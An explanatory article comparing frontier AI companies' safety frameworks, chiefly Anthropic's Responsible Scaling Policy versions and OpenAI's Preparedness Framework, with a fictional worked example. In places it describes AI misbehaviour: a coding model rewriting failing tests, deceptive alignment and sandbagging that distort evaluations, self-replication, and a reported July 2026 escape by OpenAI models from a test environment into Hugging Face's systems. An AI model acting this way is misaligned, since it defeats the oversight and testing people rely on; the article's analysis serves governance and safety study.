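# AI companies' safety frameworks for catastrophic risk and their commitments on superintelligence

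## What is a frontier AI safety framework?

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which an AI developer states which severe risks it tests its models for, how dangerous a model must be before it acts, and what it then does. "Frontier" refers to the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Anthropic, which makes Claude, published the first framework in September 2023, and by December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, largely invented the format. Titles differ (Responsible Scaling Policy, Preparedness Framework, Frontier Safety Framework), but the basic idea is to write down what the developer would consider too dangerous before it has such a model ready to release.

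### The basic terms

Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of mass casualties or vast economic damage. Each company sets its own threshold. When Anthropic (2023) announced its policy, it wrote of "large scale devastation" that could happen in two ways. People could misuse a model, for instance to build a biological weapon, or a model could act on its own in ways its designers did not intend.

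Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers intended. It can be minor, as when a coding model rewrites a failing test so that it passes instead of fixing the bug. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably correct, restrict or shut down an AI system. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) gives the example of a model that can acquire money, copy itself to new computers and adapt to obstacles. With even a few human helpers, such a system might be impractical to shut down.

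Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as human-equivalent AI. Most people who use the term agree on little more than that, and there is no agreed test for it. Superintelligence, or ASI, is AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. One route from AGI to ASI is recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems build more capable successors, which then do the same. The loop is "full" when no human takes part.

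Since 29 September 2026, "super intelligence" has also had a different, official meaning in the United States. President Trump signed an executive order that day which, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence". The order's text, reproduced in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives the new term the existing statutory definition of AI. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals people have set, including film recommenders. Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) points out that the order changes no statute and imposes no duty on private companies. The order also gave the president's science adviser until late November 2026 to propose a new legal definition, which only Congress could adopt. Tom's Hardware's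 *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) warned that the usage would cause confusion, and it does, because a "super intelligence" accord signed in Washington may concern only today's models.

### The if-then structure, with an example

Most frameworks rest on a promise that if a model has a particular dangerous ability, the developer will delay release or further training until specific safeguards are in place. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the fullest public explanation of this approach, and the example below borrows its reasoning. The company in the example, Larkfield, and its test results are fictional.

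**A framework names a risk.** Larkfield worries that a model could take the place of an expert adviser on biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make such weapons, and even fewer would want to. A widely available model with an expert's knowledge would remove the expertise barrier.

**Describe a capability threshold.** This is the level of ability that triggers the safeguards. Larkfield describes a person with a college degree, $50,000, six months and no relevant training, and sets the threshold at a model that would give this person more than a 10% chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. (These figures are the Carnegie Endowment's own illustrations.)

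Developers can't test for a dangerous ability by having someone release a real weapon, so they use substitutes, either laboratory tasks with harmless materials or written questions. Most substitutes are easier than the real task, so a model that fails them very probably lacks the dangerous ability, but a model that passes may or may not have it.

Larkfield uses 200 troubleshooting questions on which human specialists average 70%. It reasons that a model scoring well below the specialists cannot replace one, so it sets its alarm at 50%, which leaves a safety margin of 20 points. The new model scores 46%. A team then spends two weeks on better prompts, search tools and extra training, because a determined attacker would do the same, and the score rises to 54%. Testers call this work elicitation. The higher score counts, and it is above the alarm level, so the safeguards become mandatory even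 though nobody has shown that the model can do what the threshold describes.

Larkfield's previous model scored 38% on the same test, with the same effort, six months before the current model scored 54%. At that rate of 16 points per half-year, a 20-point margin would last seven and a half months. The margin must also allow for sampling error, since a score of 54% on 200 questions has a 95% interval of roughly 47% to 61%. If progress doubles in speed, the margin would last less than four months, which may be less time than the safeguards take to build.

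**Apply safeguards.** Some safeguards limit what users can get out of the model by training it to refuse, screening requests, or removing hazardous knowledge. Others protect the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model privately and strip out its refusals. Anyone can do the same if a company publishes the weights, so the only dependable safeguard for a model intended for open release may be to withhold them.

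**Decide whether to train or deploy.** Larkfield hires outsiders to attack its safeguards (red teaming). Within two days they find a phrasing that gets past the refusals. Larkfield adds a second model to screen the answers, and three more weeks of attacks fail. But its security team needs two months to secure the weights against a well-funded criminal group. Larkfield therefore postpones the release by two months, keeps the model on isolated machines and does not begin training a larger one. If the model had clearly crossed the threshold itself, the Carnegie Endowment's version of the commitment would bar Larkfield from even storing it without adequate security.

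Larkfield publishes the score, the elicitation effort, the margin and the safeguards. It leaves out the questions and the successful attack, which it shares with a government testing institute instead.

Real frameworks are seldom this numerical, and companies use judgement to decide much of what Larkfield decided by arithmetic. METR says xAI and the start-up Magic rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks, unlike most of the others. Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds by arguing that the science is too young for anything stricter.

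### Where the idea came from

METR, then called ARC Evals, set out the scheme in September 2023 under the name "responsible scaling policy", after consulting with several parties. A developer adopting one would specify five things: the limits beyond which scaling up becomes unsafe, the protections it relies on, the evaluations that give early warning, its response if a model passes the limits, and how outsiders can hold it to these commitments. Part of the appeal was political. People who expected disaster soon and people who thought the worry premature could both accept such a policy, because it would bind developers only if dangerous abilities appeared. A Carnegie Endowment publication makes the same case, but its author had helped METR develop the idea, so the two endorsements are not independent.

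METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not offer them as a substitute for regulation. It also foresaw that careful companies might slow down while careless ones continued, and it suggested a provision, here called a competitor clause, that lets a company relax a safeguard if its rivals apply nothing comparable. Under METR's version, the company would first have to try every alternative, including intensive lobbying for regulation, and then tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe.

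Anthropic published its policy on 19 September 2023, a week before METR's page. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes the policy's most notable feature as a promise to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever the company's safety procedures could not keep up with its models. OpenAI followed late that year with a Preparedness Framework marked "Beta", and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. All three companies have since rewritten their documents.

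### What the Seoul commitments promise

On 21 May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments turned a practice of three companies into a pledge by sixteen. The signatories named in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, together with Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. Four more companies joined later. Each undertook to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, which France held in February 2025. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces in an unofficial copy, have eight numbered paragraphs. In them the companies promise to:

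- I. assess the risks of their frontier models across the life cycle, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training;
- II. set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explain how they chose them, and monitor how close a model comes;
- III. state how they will identify and apply safeguards that keep risks within the thresholds;
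- IV. set out what they will do if a model meets or exceeds a threshold, and continue only if they assess that the remaining risk would stay below it;
- V. keep investing in their ability to do all this;
- VI. adhere to the above, and assign the roles and resources it requires;
- VII. report publicly on implementation, except where that would increase risk or disclose commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit, and share more with trusted actors such as their home governments;
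- VIII. explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing the risks, the framework and the company's adherence to it.

The strongest promise is at the end of paragraph IV, where the companies commit, "in the extreme", "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. This covers training as well as release, so a company could not satisfy it simply by keeping a dangerous model in-house.

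However, the company chooses the threshold, with government input "as appropriate", and judges whether the remaining risk is below it. It could therefore satisfy the clause with a threshold so high that it would never stop anything. The signatories called the arrangement voluntary and reserved the right to change their approach if they give reasons in public. Participants in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, and that outsiders should be able to verify them. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the Seoul pledge in the UK government's press release and added that regulation would have to accompany it.

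### What the frameworks have in common

METR compared the twelve published policies in December 2025 and counted how many contained each of nine elements.

| Element | Policies out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 |
| Accountability, such as board or outside oversight | 12 |
| A procedure for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
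| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Elicitation of a model's full abilities in tests | 7 |

The count shows which elements each policy includes but shows little about how strong they are. xAI's policy, for example, is counted as having capability thresholds because it outlines thresholds that the company "may utilize". The count also reflects the policies at one point in time, and METR's *Published company policies*, an index on the organisation's website, has since moved from version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy to version 3.1. Every company promised safeguards and some form of oversight. The rarest elements were testing a model at full strength and halting development, the two that matter most in the Larkfield example.

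The policies most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Only three of the twelve, Google DeepMind's, Naver's and xAI's, named misalignment or loss of control among their threat models, although several others covered autonomous abilities that could lead to either. Cohere's policy focused on more ordinary harms, such as malware and discriminatory outputs. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework.

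### Measuring in time, and being able to stop

A safety framework assumes that people can measure a danger before it is realised. METR conceded in 2023 that nobody could be sure of building tests that catch early warning signs without constant false alarms. The Carnegie Endowment doubted that anyone will ever fully rule out a dangerous ability in a given model. Testers may fail to draw out what the model can do, or somebody may find a better way of using it after release. Tests can also overstate a model's ability if it has memorised the answers. Larkfield's margin helps with errors of a few points, but not if the model itself distorts the result. Some policies already include tests for deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while they are watching and pursues others when they are not. Such a model's score is only a lower bound on its ability, and the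 size of the gap is unknown.

It also assumes that people will be willing and able to stop. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that they have already failed to do so. It says that commitments written in 2020 might have called for a pause once AI showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behaviour, and that development continued after AI did. The argument is weakened by the fact that the essay's 2020 list was written with hindsight and no company had signed one. Still, the essay identifies a real temptation to treat a threshold that seemed alarming in advance as an ordinary engineering problem once a commercially valuable model reaches it.

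For some AI abilities, no known safeguard would be enough. METR included in this group AI that could cause human extinction and AI that could quickly lead to such a system by automating AI research. It suggested that a policy might respond with an indefinite pause until the science of protection catches up. The company would have to stop with no date for resuming, while its rivals continue. It would also have to learn of the danger early enough. A developer that discovers late that its model coaches would-be poisoners can still withdraw the model from its servers, provided nobody has copied the weights. If the danger is that people will lose the ability to shut a system down, the developer has to stop before that happens, and so without the proof that a loss of control would provide.

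## What does Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy commit it to?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy now commits the company mainly to disclosure. Anthropic must publish plans for improving its safeguards, report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and submit some of those reports to outside review. Until February 2026, it also promised to stop training or releasing models whenever its safeguards fell behind, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the current text, took effect on 8 July 2026 and contains a much narrower promise to delay, which depends on how close and how careful Anthropic's rivals are.

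### The original design

Anthropic modelled the AI Safety Levels (ASLs) in its first policy on biosafety levels, the four-step scale for how tightly a laboratory must contain a dangerous organism. Each level required stronger safeguards than the one below. ASL-1 covered systems that posed no real risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program, and ASL-2 covered the chatbots of 2023. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or could act on their own to a limited degree. Anthropic left the definition of ASL-4 for later.

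The promise to pause if those safeguards were not ready remained in the policy until Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which opens with a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection. Anthropic had already loosened the details around that promise in October 2024, when it dropped a required sixfold buffer between its models and a threshold because it thought the science of testing was too immature to justify a precise figure. It also replaced its threshold for autonomous replication with a checkpoint that prompts further tests and preparation. Autonomous replication means a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running.

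Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the first time on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the weapons threshold, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution. Eight days earlier, version 2.2 of the policy had removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security must withstand. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons danger came from large numbers of users getting past a model's refusals, and that the few employees able to steal a model hardly changed the risk. That may well be right, but relaxing a standard eight days before having to meet it invites suspicion. The Opus 4 release is still the best evidence that the old design could work, since an inconclusive test result led to stronger safeguards. It did not test the promise to pause, because the safeguards were ready in time.

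| Version | Effective date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First policy |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Separates capability thresholds from safeguards; drops tests fixed in advance |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Adds a threshold for helping state weapons programmes; splits the AI research threshold in two |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Excludes sophisticated insiders from ASL-3 security |
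| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Complete rewrite; removes the general promise to pause |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Redefines the automated research threshold; notes that Anthropic may pause even when no commitment requires it |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, request outside reviews and approve reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revises the threshold for novel weapons and the rules for reports on individual models |
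| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Redefines the automated research threshold again; guarantees the unredacted Risk Report to 200 employees, no longer to all regular staff |

### What Anthropic will do alone

For each capability threshold, Version 3 of the policy lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do, and a more ambitious recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" these recommendations "unilaterally".

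Nearly all the recommendations ask a developer to make a "strong argument" that a particular catastrophe is unlikely. This is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Anthropic found that fixed lists of safeguards for future models were "overly rigid", and it now uses the ASL labels only for protections that already exist. It admits that companies may have very different ideas of a good safety case. It would prefer that third parties with authority over all the leading developers decide which arguments are good enough.

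Anthropic's plans for itself are less demanding than the policy's recommendations for AI developers. One threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have enough access and skill at deception to commit sabotage, for instance by manipulating how a company trains its next model. The policy recommends that a developer argue convincingly that its systems will not do this. Anthropic itself plans to describe its systems' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring, and the level of risk. It expects to meet the recommendation too, but does not guarantee this because future models may be able to detect and manipulate the tests.

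### The chemical and biological thresholds

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. Its older thresholds also covered radiological and nuclear weapons, which no longer have their own entry.

| | CB-1 | CB-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon | A known type with serious potential for catastrophic damage | A novel type that could do as much harm as COVID-19 or more |
| Whom the model helps | People with basic technical training, such as a science degree | A team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes |
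| What it does for them | Significantly helps them make or obtain the weapon and use it | Replaces a world-leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps hundreds |
| Anthropic's own plan | Keep ASL-3 protections or better | Apply protections of at least that strength to more kinds of use; advise policymakers on detection and response |
| Recommendation to the industry | Show that individuals and small teams do not become significantly more dangerous | Show the same for well-funded attackers, probably with much stronger security |

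The ASL-3 protections include classifiers, which are separate models that screen conversations for dangerous content, and rewards for outsiders who find ways around them. Trusted users, such as vetted researchers, can get exemptions.

In the footnotes to CB-2, Anthropic compares what a team could do with the new model to what it could do in a world with only the best AI of 2023. This fixed baseline is useful because a company that compared each model only with the one before could find a small difference every time and never notice that the differences had added up to a threshold. But neither threshold has a number, unlike the 10% chance in the Larkfield example, and Anthropic says it can't yet specify in advance which tests will decide whether a model has reached one. This leaves the company's assessors to decide what "significantly help" means.

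For CB-2, Anthropic recommends much stronger security than it promises to use itself. It recommends roughly SL4, the fourth of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. SL4 is meant to withstand the hackers of leading states. Under its own plan, Anthropic could use protections no stronger than those it first used in 2025, even when releasing a model that could replace a leading weapons scientist, as long as those protections covered the relevant uses.

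### Roadmaps and Risk Reports

The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic describes them as "not hard commitments" but as goals against which it will grade itself, and says it will try not to weaken them merely because it has failed to meet them. In February 2026, for example, it set itself the goal of finding ways past its weapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it built an automated attack system, compared the results with bounties run between April and September, and completed the goal on 6 October, almost three months early. Unlike many corporate pledges, the goal was specific enough that Anthropic could have failed to meet it, but Anthropic judged the result itself.

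The policy relies more on Risk Reports. Each one covers all the models Anthropic has released, plus any it uses only internally that pose significantly greater risks from sabotage or automated research, whereas a system card describes one model at its release. For each danger, the company must describe the evidence, the safeguards and the remaining risk, then explain why the benefits justify that risk. It must also report changes to its earlier safeguards and any Roadmap goals it missed. The first report, from February 2026, is more than 100 pages long and covers topics such as how Anthropic monitors its own staff's use of Claude.

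Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that the company failed to meet an earlier form of this requirement when it gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, partly because the policy was ambiguous. Anthropic revised the clause in version 3.3.

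Anthropic must include one section of a Risk Report only if it judges the industry's overall risk to be high and argues that its own models add little to the danger that rivals' models create anyway. In that section, it must explain how its safeguards compare with its rivals', what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

### Who reviews the reports, and who decides

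Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report when it covers a "highly capable" model (one past the automated research threshold) and the public version omits so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects members of Anthropic's board, can request a review at other times. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. They receive an almost complete text, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days, including whether they think the redactions were fair.

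METR reviewed the sections on automated research in the February and August reports before Anthropic had declared any model highly capable. In February the company argued that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. On the August report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

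*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes how Anthropic reported on a threshold that involves a doubling of the pace of AI progress. Anthropic's public report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2", and METR calculated from the private version that the company's own figures implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was true, but readers of the public version alone could not have known how close the figure was to 2. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and at Anthropic still leaned towards the view that the models had not crossed the threshold in July.

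So the reviews do find things that the public reports leave out. But METR published its August review on 5 November, sixteen weeks after the date the report covers, and by then Anthropic had newer models. Readers also can't check much of METR's work. Anthropic let METR freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence behind them. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and would also help other companies to speed up. He accepted that the redactions made METR's findings harder to verify. His reason is fair, but it also suits Anthropic, so METR's independence matters a good deal. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating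 AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR takes no payment from AI companies for its work, although they give it access to their models and free use of them.

Within Anthropic, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, McCandlish, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what the company does next. The board and the Trust normally learn of the decision afterwards. The board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report itself only when the comparison with rivals plays a major part in the decision to go ahead. The two executives also propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust, which has no veto.

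Employees provide another check. At least 200 of them see each Risk Report in full, staff can report breaches anonymously, and Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people raising safety concerns in public. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

### When Anthropic would still delay

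An appendix to the policy contains the remaining commitments to delay. They apply only to highly capable models, and so only to those past the automated research threshold. A model that crossed CB-2 without crossing that threshold would not trigger them, however dangerous its advice on pathogens. For a model that does qualify, Anthropic's obligation depends on its competitors:

- **Anthropic is ahead.** If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it must make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment for as long as this takes, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
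- **Its rivals are close, and all of them are careful.** If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a good safety case, Anthropic must match or exceed their overall reduction of risk. It will delay until it does.
- **At least one close rival is careless.** Neither promise applies. Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match a better safeguard that a competitor has introduced, if it can do so at no greater cost, but it need not delay in the meantime.

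Suppose Larkfield has adopted these terms, is ahead of its competitors, and needs six months to secure a highly capable model. After four months, it learns that a competitor will release an equally capable model in a few weeks, with weak safeguards. Larkfield's duty to wait ends at that point, with two months of work left to do.

Anthropic also has no obligation to wait if it cannot establish its rivals' position. Each of its promises to delay requires clear or strong evidence about other companies' secret plans, and Anthropic concedes that it will often not have enough information. Under the if-then scheme, by contrast, a developer that could not rule out danger had to act as if the danger were real.

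The appendix became more than hypothetical in November 2026. Zinner quotes a stock-market filing of 10 November in which Anthropic determined that it had met the automated research threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. A day earlier, it had judged that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, had not crossed the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The commitments also cover a highly capable model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", but the filing gives no date for one, and the company said it was still "evaluating the implications". Even if such a model is imminent, Anthropic would need clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. That evidence seems hard to get when several companies are releasing models of similar strength.

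Anthropic may also pause when it isn't required to, and says it would "strongly consider" doing so. It has since delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, a step Amodei presented as voluntary, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

### Was Anthropic right to drop the general pause?

When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, it presented the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. In the policy itself, Anthropic justifies dropping the pause by arguing that the danger to society depends on what every leading developer does. If one stopped to build safeguards while the others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The world could then end up less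 safe than if nobody had stopped.

This is a reasonable argument for making the promise conditional, but a less convincing one for what Anthropic did, because the company acknowledges that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen". The competitor clause that METR proposed in 2023 was milder, because a company could use it only as a last resort and had to admit the danger. Anthropic could have kept its pledge and added such a clause. Version 3 does keep parts of the idea, since Anthropic must admit when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms and must account for its lobbying if it relies on the comparison with rivals. But it drops the presumption that Anthropic will stop unless it can justify continuing.

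The personal essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence of the change from inside Anthropic, correctly points out that the company could always revise its policy, and that earlier versions warned it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. People who thought Anthropic could not change its commitments were therefore mistaken. But under the old policy, releasing a model without adequate safeguards meant either breaking a public promise or publicly rewriting it, and both were embarrassing enough to deter the company. Under version 3, it can release such a model and still comply, provided it explains itself in a Risk Report.

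In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi's main objection is that models no longer have to meet any requirement before release. He is mostly right. The Responsible Scaling Officer still approves deployments on the basis of risk assessments, but the policy no longer sets a standard that every model must meet first. However, thezvi goes too far in suggesting that Anthropic would never delay because it had failed to match careful competitors. Version 3.4 requires a delay in that case for highly capable models, if every close competitor is careful.

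*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), is more sympathetic. GovAI sees some value in a company being honest about the limits on what it can do, since a promise that Anthropic would abandon as soon as it became hard to keep would only have given false comfort. But it also worries that other companies will now weaken their own frameworks. On this point, Anthropic's position conflicts with its own account of how it does good. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top" in which rivals copy Anthropic's responsible practices, partly because job candidates tell them that those practices are why they chose Anthropic. If the effect is as strong as he believes, competitors will notice a retreat too. Legislators may notice as well, since the early frameworks were, by GovAI's account, among the foundations of AI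 laws in California, New York and the European Union.

Amodei also writes that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great and that he believes it can be built safely. If Anthropic ever stopped believing it could be built safely, he adds, "we would stop". This statement goes further than anything in the policy. It also fits poorly with the argument for removing the pause, which is that a careful company that stops alone may leave the world less safe.

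Critics argue that decisions are not commitments. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, listed reasons to doubt Anthropic. They included version 3 of the policy and a separate framework that he said contained no binding rules on the company's internal use of its models. thezvi reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei replied with his own list, which included the delay of Mythos and unusually aggressive filtering of biological content, both of which required some sacrifice from the company. These decisions are good evidence of how Anthropic's current leaders behave, but they do not bind anyone in the future, least of all a publicly traded company that must answer to its shareholders.

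Anthropic may also change the thresholds. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, thezvi predicted that if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, Anthropic or any other leading developer would change the threshold or find another way to ignore the event. Anthropic had already rewritten the automated research threshold twice in 2026, in April and July, explaining that it had "proven difficult to operationalize". In November, contrary to this prediction, Anthropic declared the threshold met before any released model had clearly crossed it. The declaration would have had much more serious consequences under the earlier policy, which required Anthropic to stop if a model crossed a threshold without adequate safeguards.

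## What does OpenAI's Preparedness Framework commit it to?

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework commits the company not to release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards and, if the model is dangerous enough, to stop developing it. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, and since then OpenAI's framework has been the stricter of the two as written. The current text, version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dates from 15 April 2025. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would change the document, but it does not appear to have published a new version by late November. Meanwhile, it has described many new safety practices in posts on its website.

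### Which risks OpenAI tracks

The framework deals only with "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI chose a high bar so that the worst risks would get the most attention. A risk becomes a Tracked Category, with tests before each major release and safeguards prepared in advance, if it meets five criteria:

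- plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the AI's ability to severe harm;
- measurable: tests can closely track the ability;
- severe: the harm could reach the scale defined above;
- net new: nobody could cause that harm, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021;
- instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm at once, or would have no feasible way to undo it.

OpenAI tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Version 2 of the framework removed persuasion, such as using chatbots to sway voters, because OpenAI decided it did not meet the criteria for tracking. The company now handles persuasion through usage rules and misuse investigations.

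OpenAI studies five other abilities, which it calls Research Categories, without setting thresholds for them: acting autonomously over long periods, deliberately underperforming in tests (sandbagging), surviving and replicating without human help, undermining safeguards, and helping to make nuclear or radiological weapons.

Sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities from testers, is dangerous partly because it makes the model hard to measure. The same difficulty keeps it out of the stricter category, which requires that a risk be measurable. OpenAI partly makes up for this by listing "potential" responses. If it finds sandbagging, for example, it may assume a cautious upper bound on what the model can do. If a model reaches a threshold in any Tracked Category, OpenAI may also require a report on safeguards against misalignment.

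### The High and Critical levels

Each Tracked Category has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High level makes existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before deploying it. A model at the Critical level could open a new kind of route to severe harm, with no ready precedent. It needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never intends to release it.

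| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry: the ability | Gives people with basic technical training in the field meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, so that they can create a known biological or chemical threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a new germ in the US Centers for Disease Control's Class A; or, when connected to equipment, completes the whole engineering or synthesis of a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention |
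| Biology and chemistry: the response | Security controls of a High standard; safeguards against misuse of a High standard before external release | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security of a Critical standard; help improve public policy and pandemic preparedness |
| Cybersecurity: the ability | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice | With tools, finds unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and builds working attacks on them without human intervention; or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal |
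| Cybersecurity: the response | The same security and misuse safeguards; safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use; help improve cyberdefence | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security of a Critical standard |

The biological levels resemble Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2, but Anthropic plans to apply protections to a model past CB-2 and continue, whereas OpenAI has promised to halt development at its upper level. OpenAI does not specify whether the halt covers only that model or also its successors.

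The cyber category has an extra safeguard at the High level because a model skilled enough at hacking to get past OpenAI's own isolation and monitoring could stop the company from tracking any other risk. OpenAI wrote this more than a year before July 2026, when its models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Models approached these levels quickly. In *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*, OpenAI reported that success on capture-the-flag hacking exercises rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. It began planning as though each new model could reach High. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, it announced that it could not rule out Critical ability in a model called Astra. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to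 Astra* that the model had met the threshold.

Version 2 sets detailed standards for safeguards and security only at the High level. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but it did not publish an update in time. Under the framework, the lack of a standard for Critical models should itself have triggered the halt. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) likewise describes the commitment as a pause to give the company time to work out further protections.

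OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra and presented the safeguards for Critical capabilities in the September announcement. That may technically satisfy the promise, which requires OpenAI to specify a standard but doesn't require the standard to be in the framework. The promise still depends heavily on OpenAI's own judgement, because OpenAI writes the standard it must meet before resuming work.

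### From a test result to a decision

Suppose Larkfield follows OpenAI's procedure with the model that scored 54% on its biology questions. The framework covers the model because Larkfield plans to release it. It would also cover a much more capable agent meant only for Larkfield's staff, or an existing model whose weights Larkfield wanted to publish.

Larkfield starts with automated tests, which OpenAI calls scalable evaluations. Each test has an alarm level set in advance. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses requests, and they treat even its best score as a lower bound on what the model can do. Here the score is above the alarm level.

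The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of leaders from across the company. The SAG can find that the model has crossed the threshold, or it can order a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or tests by outside experts. OpenAI calls the finding a "holistic judgment", so the results inform the SAG but do not bind it.

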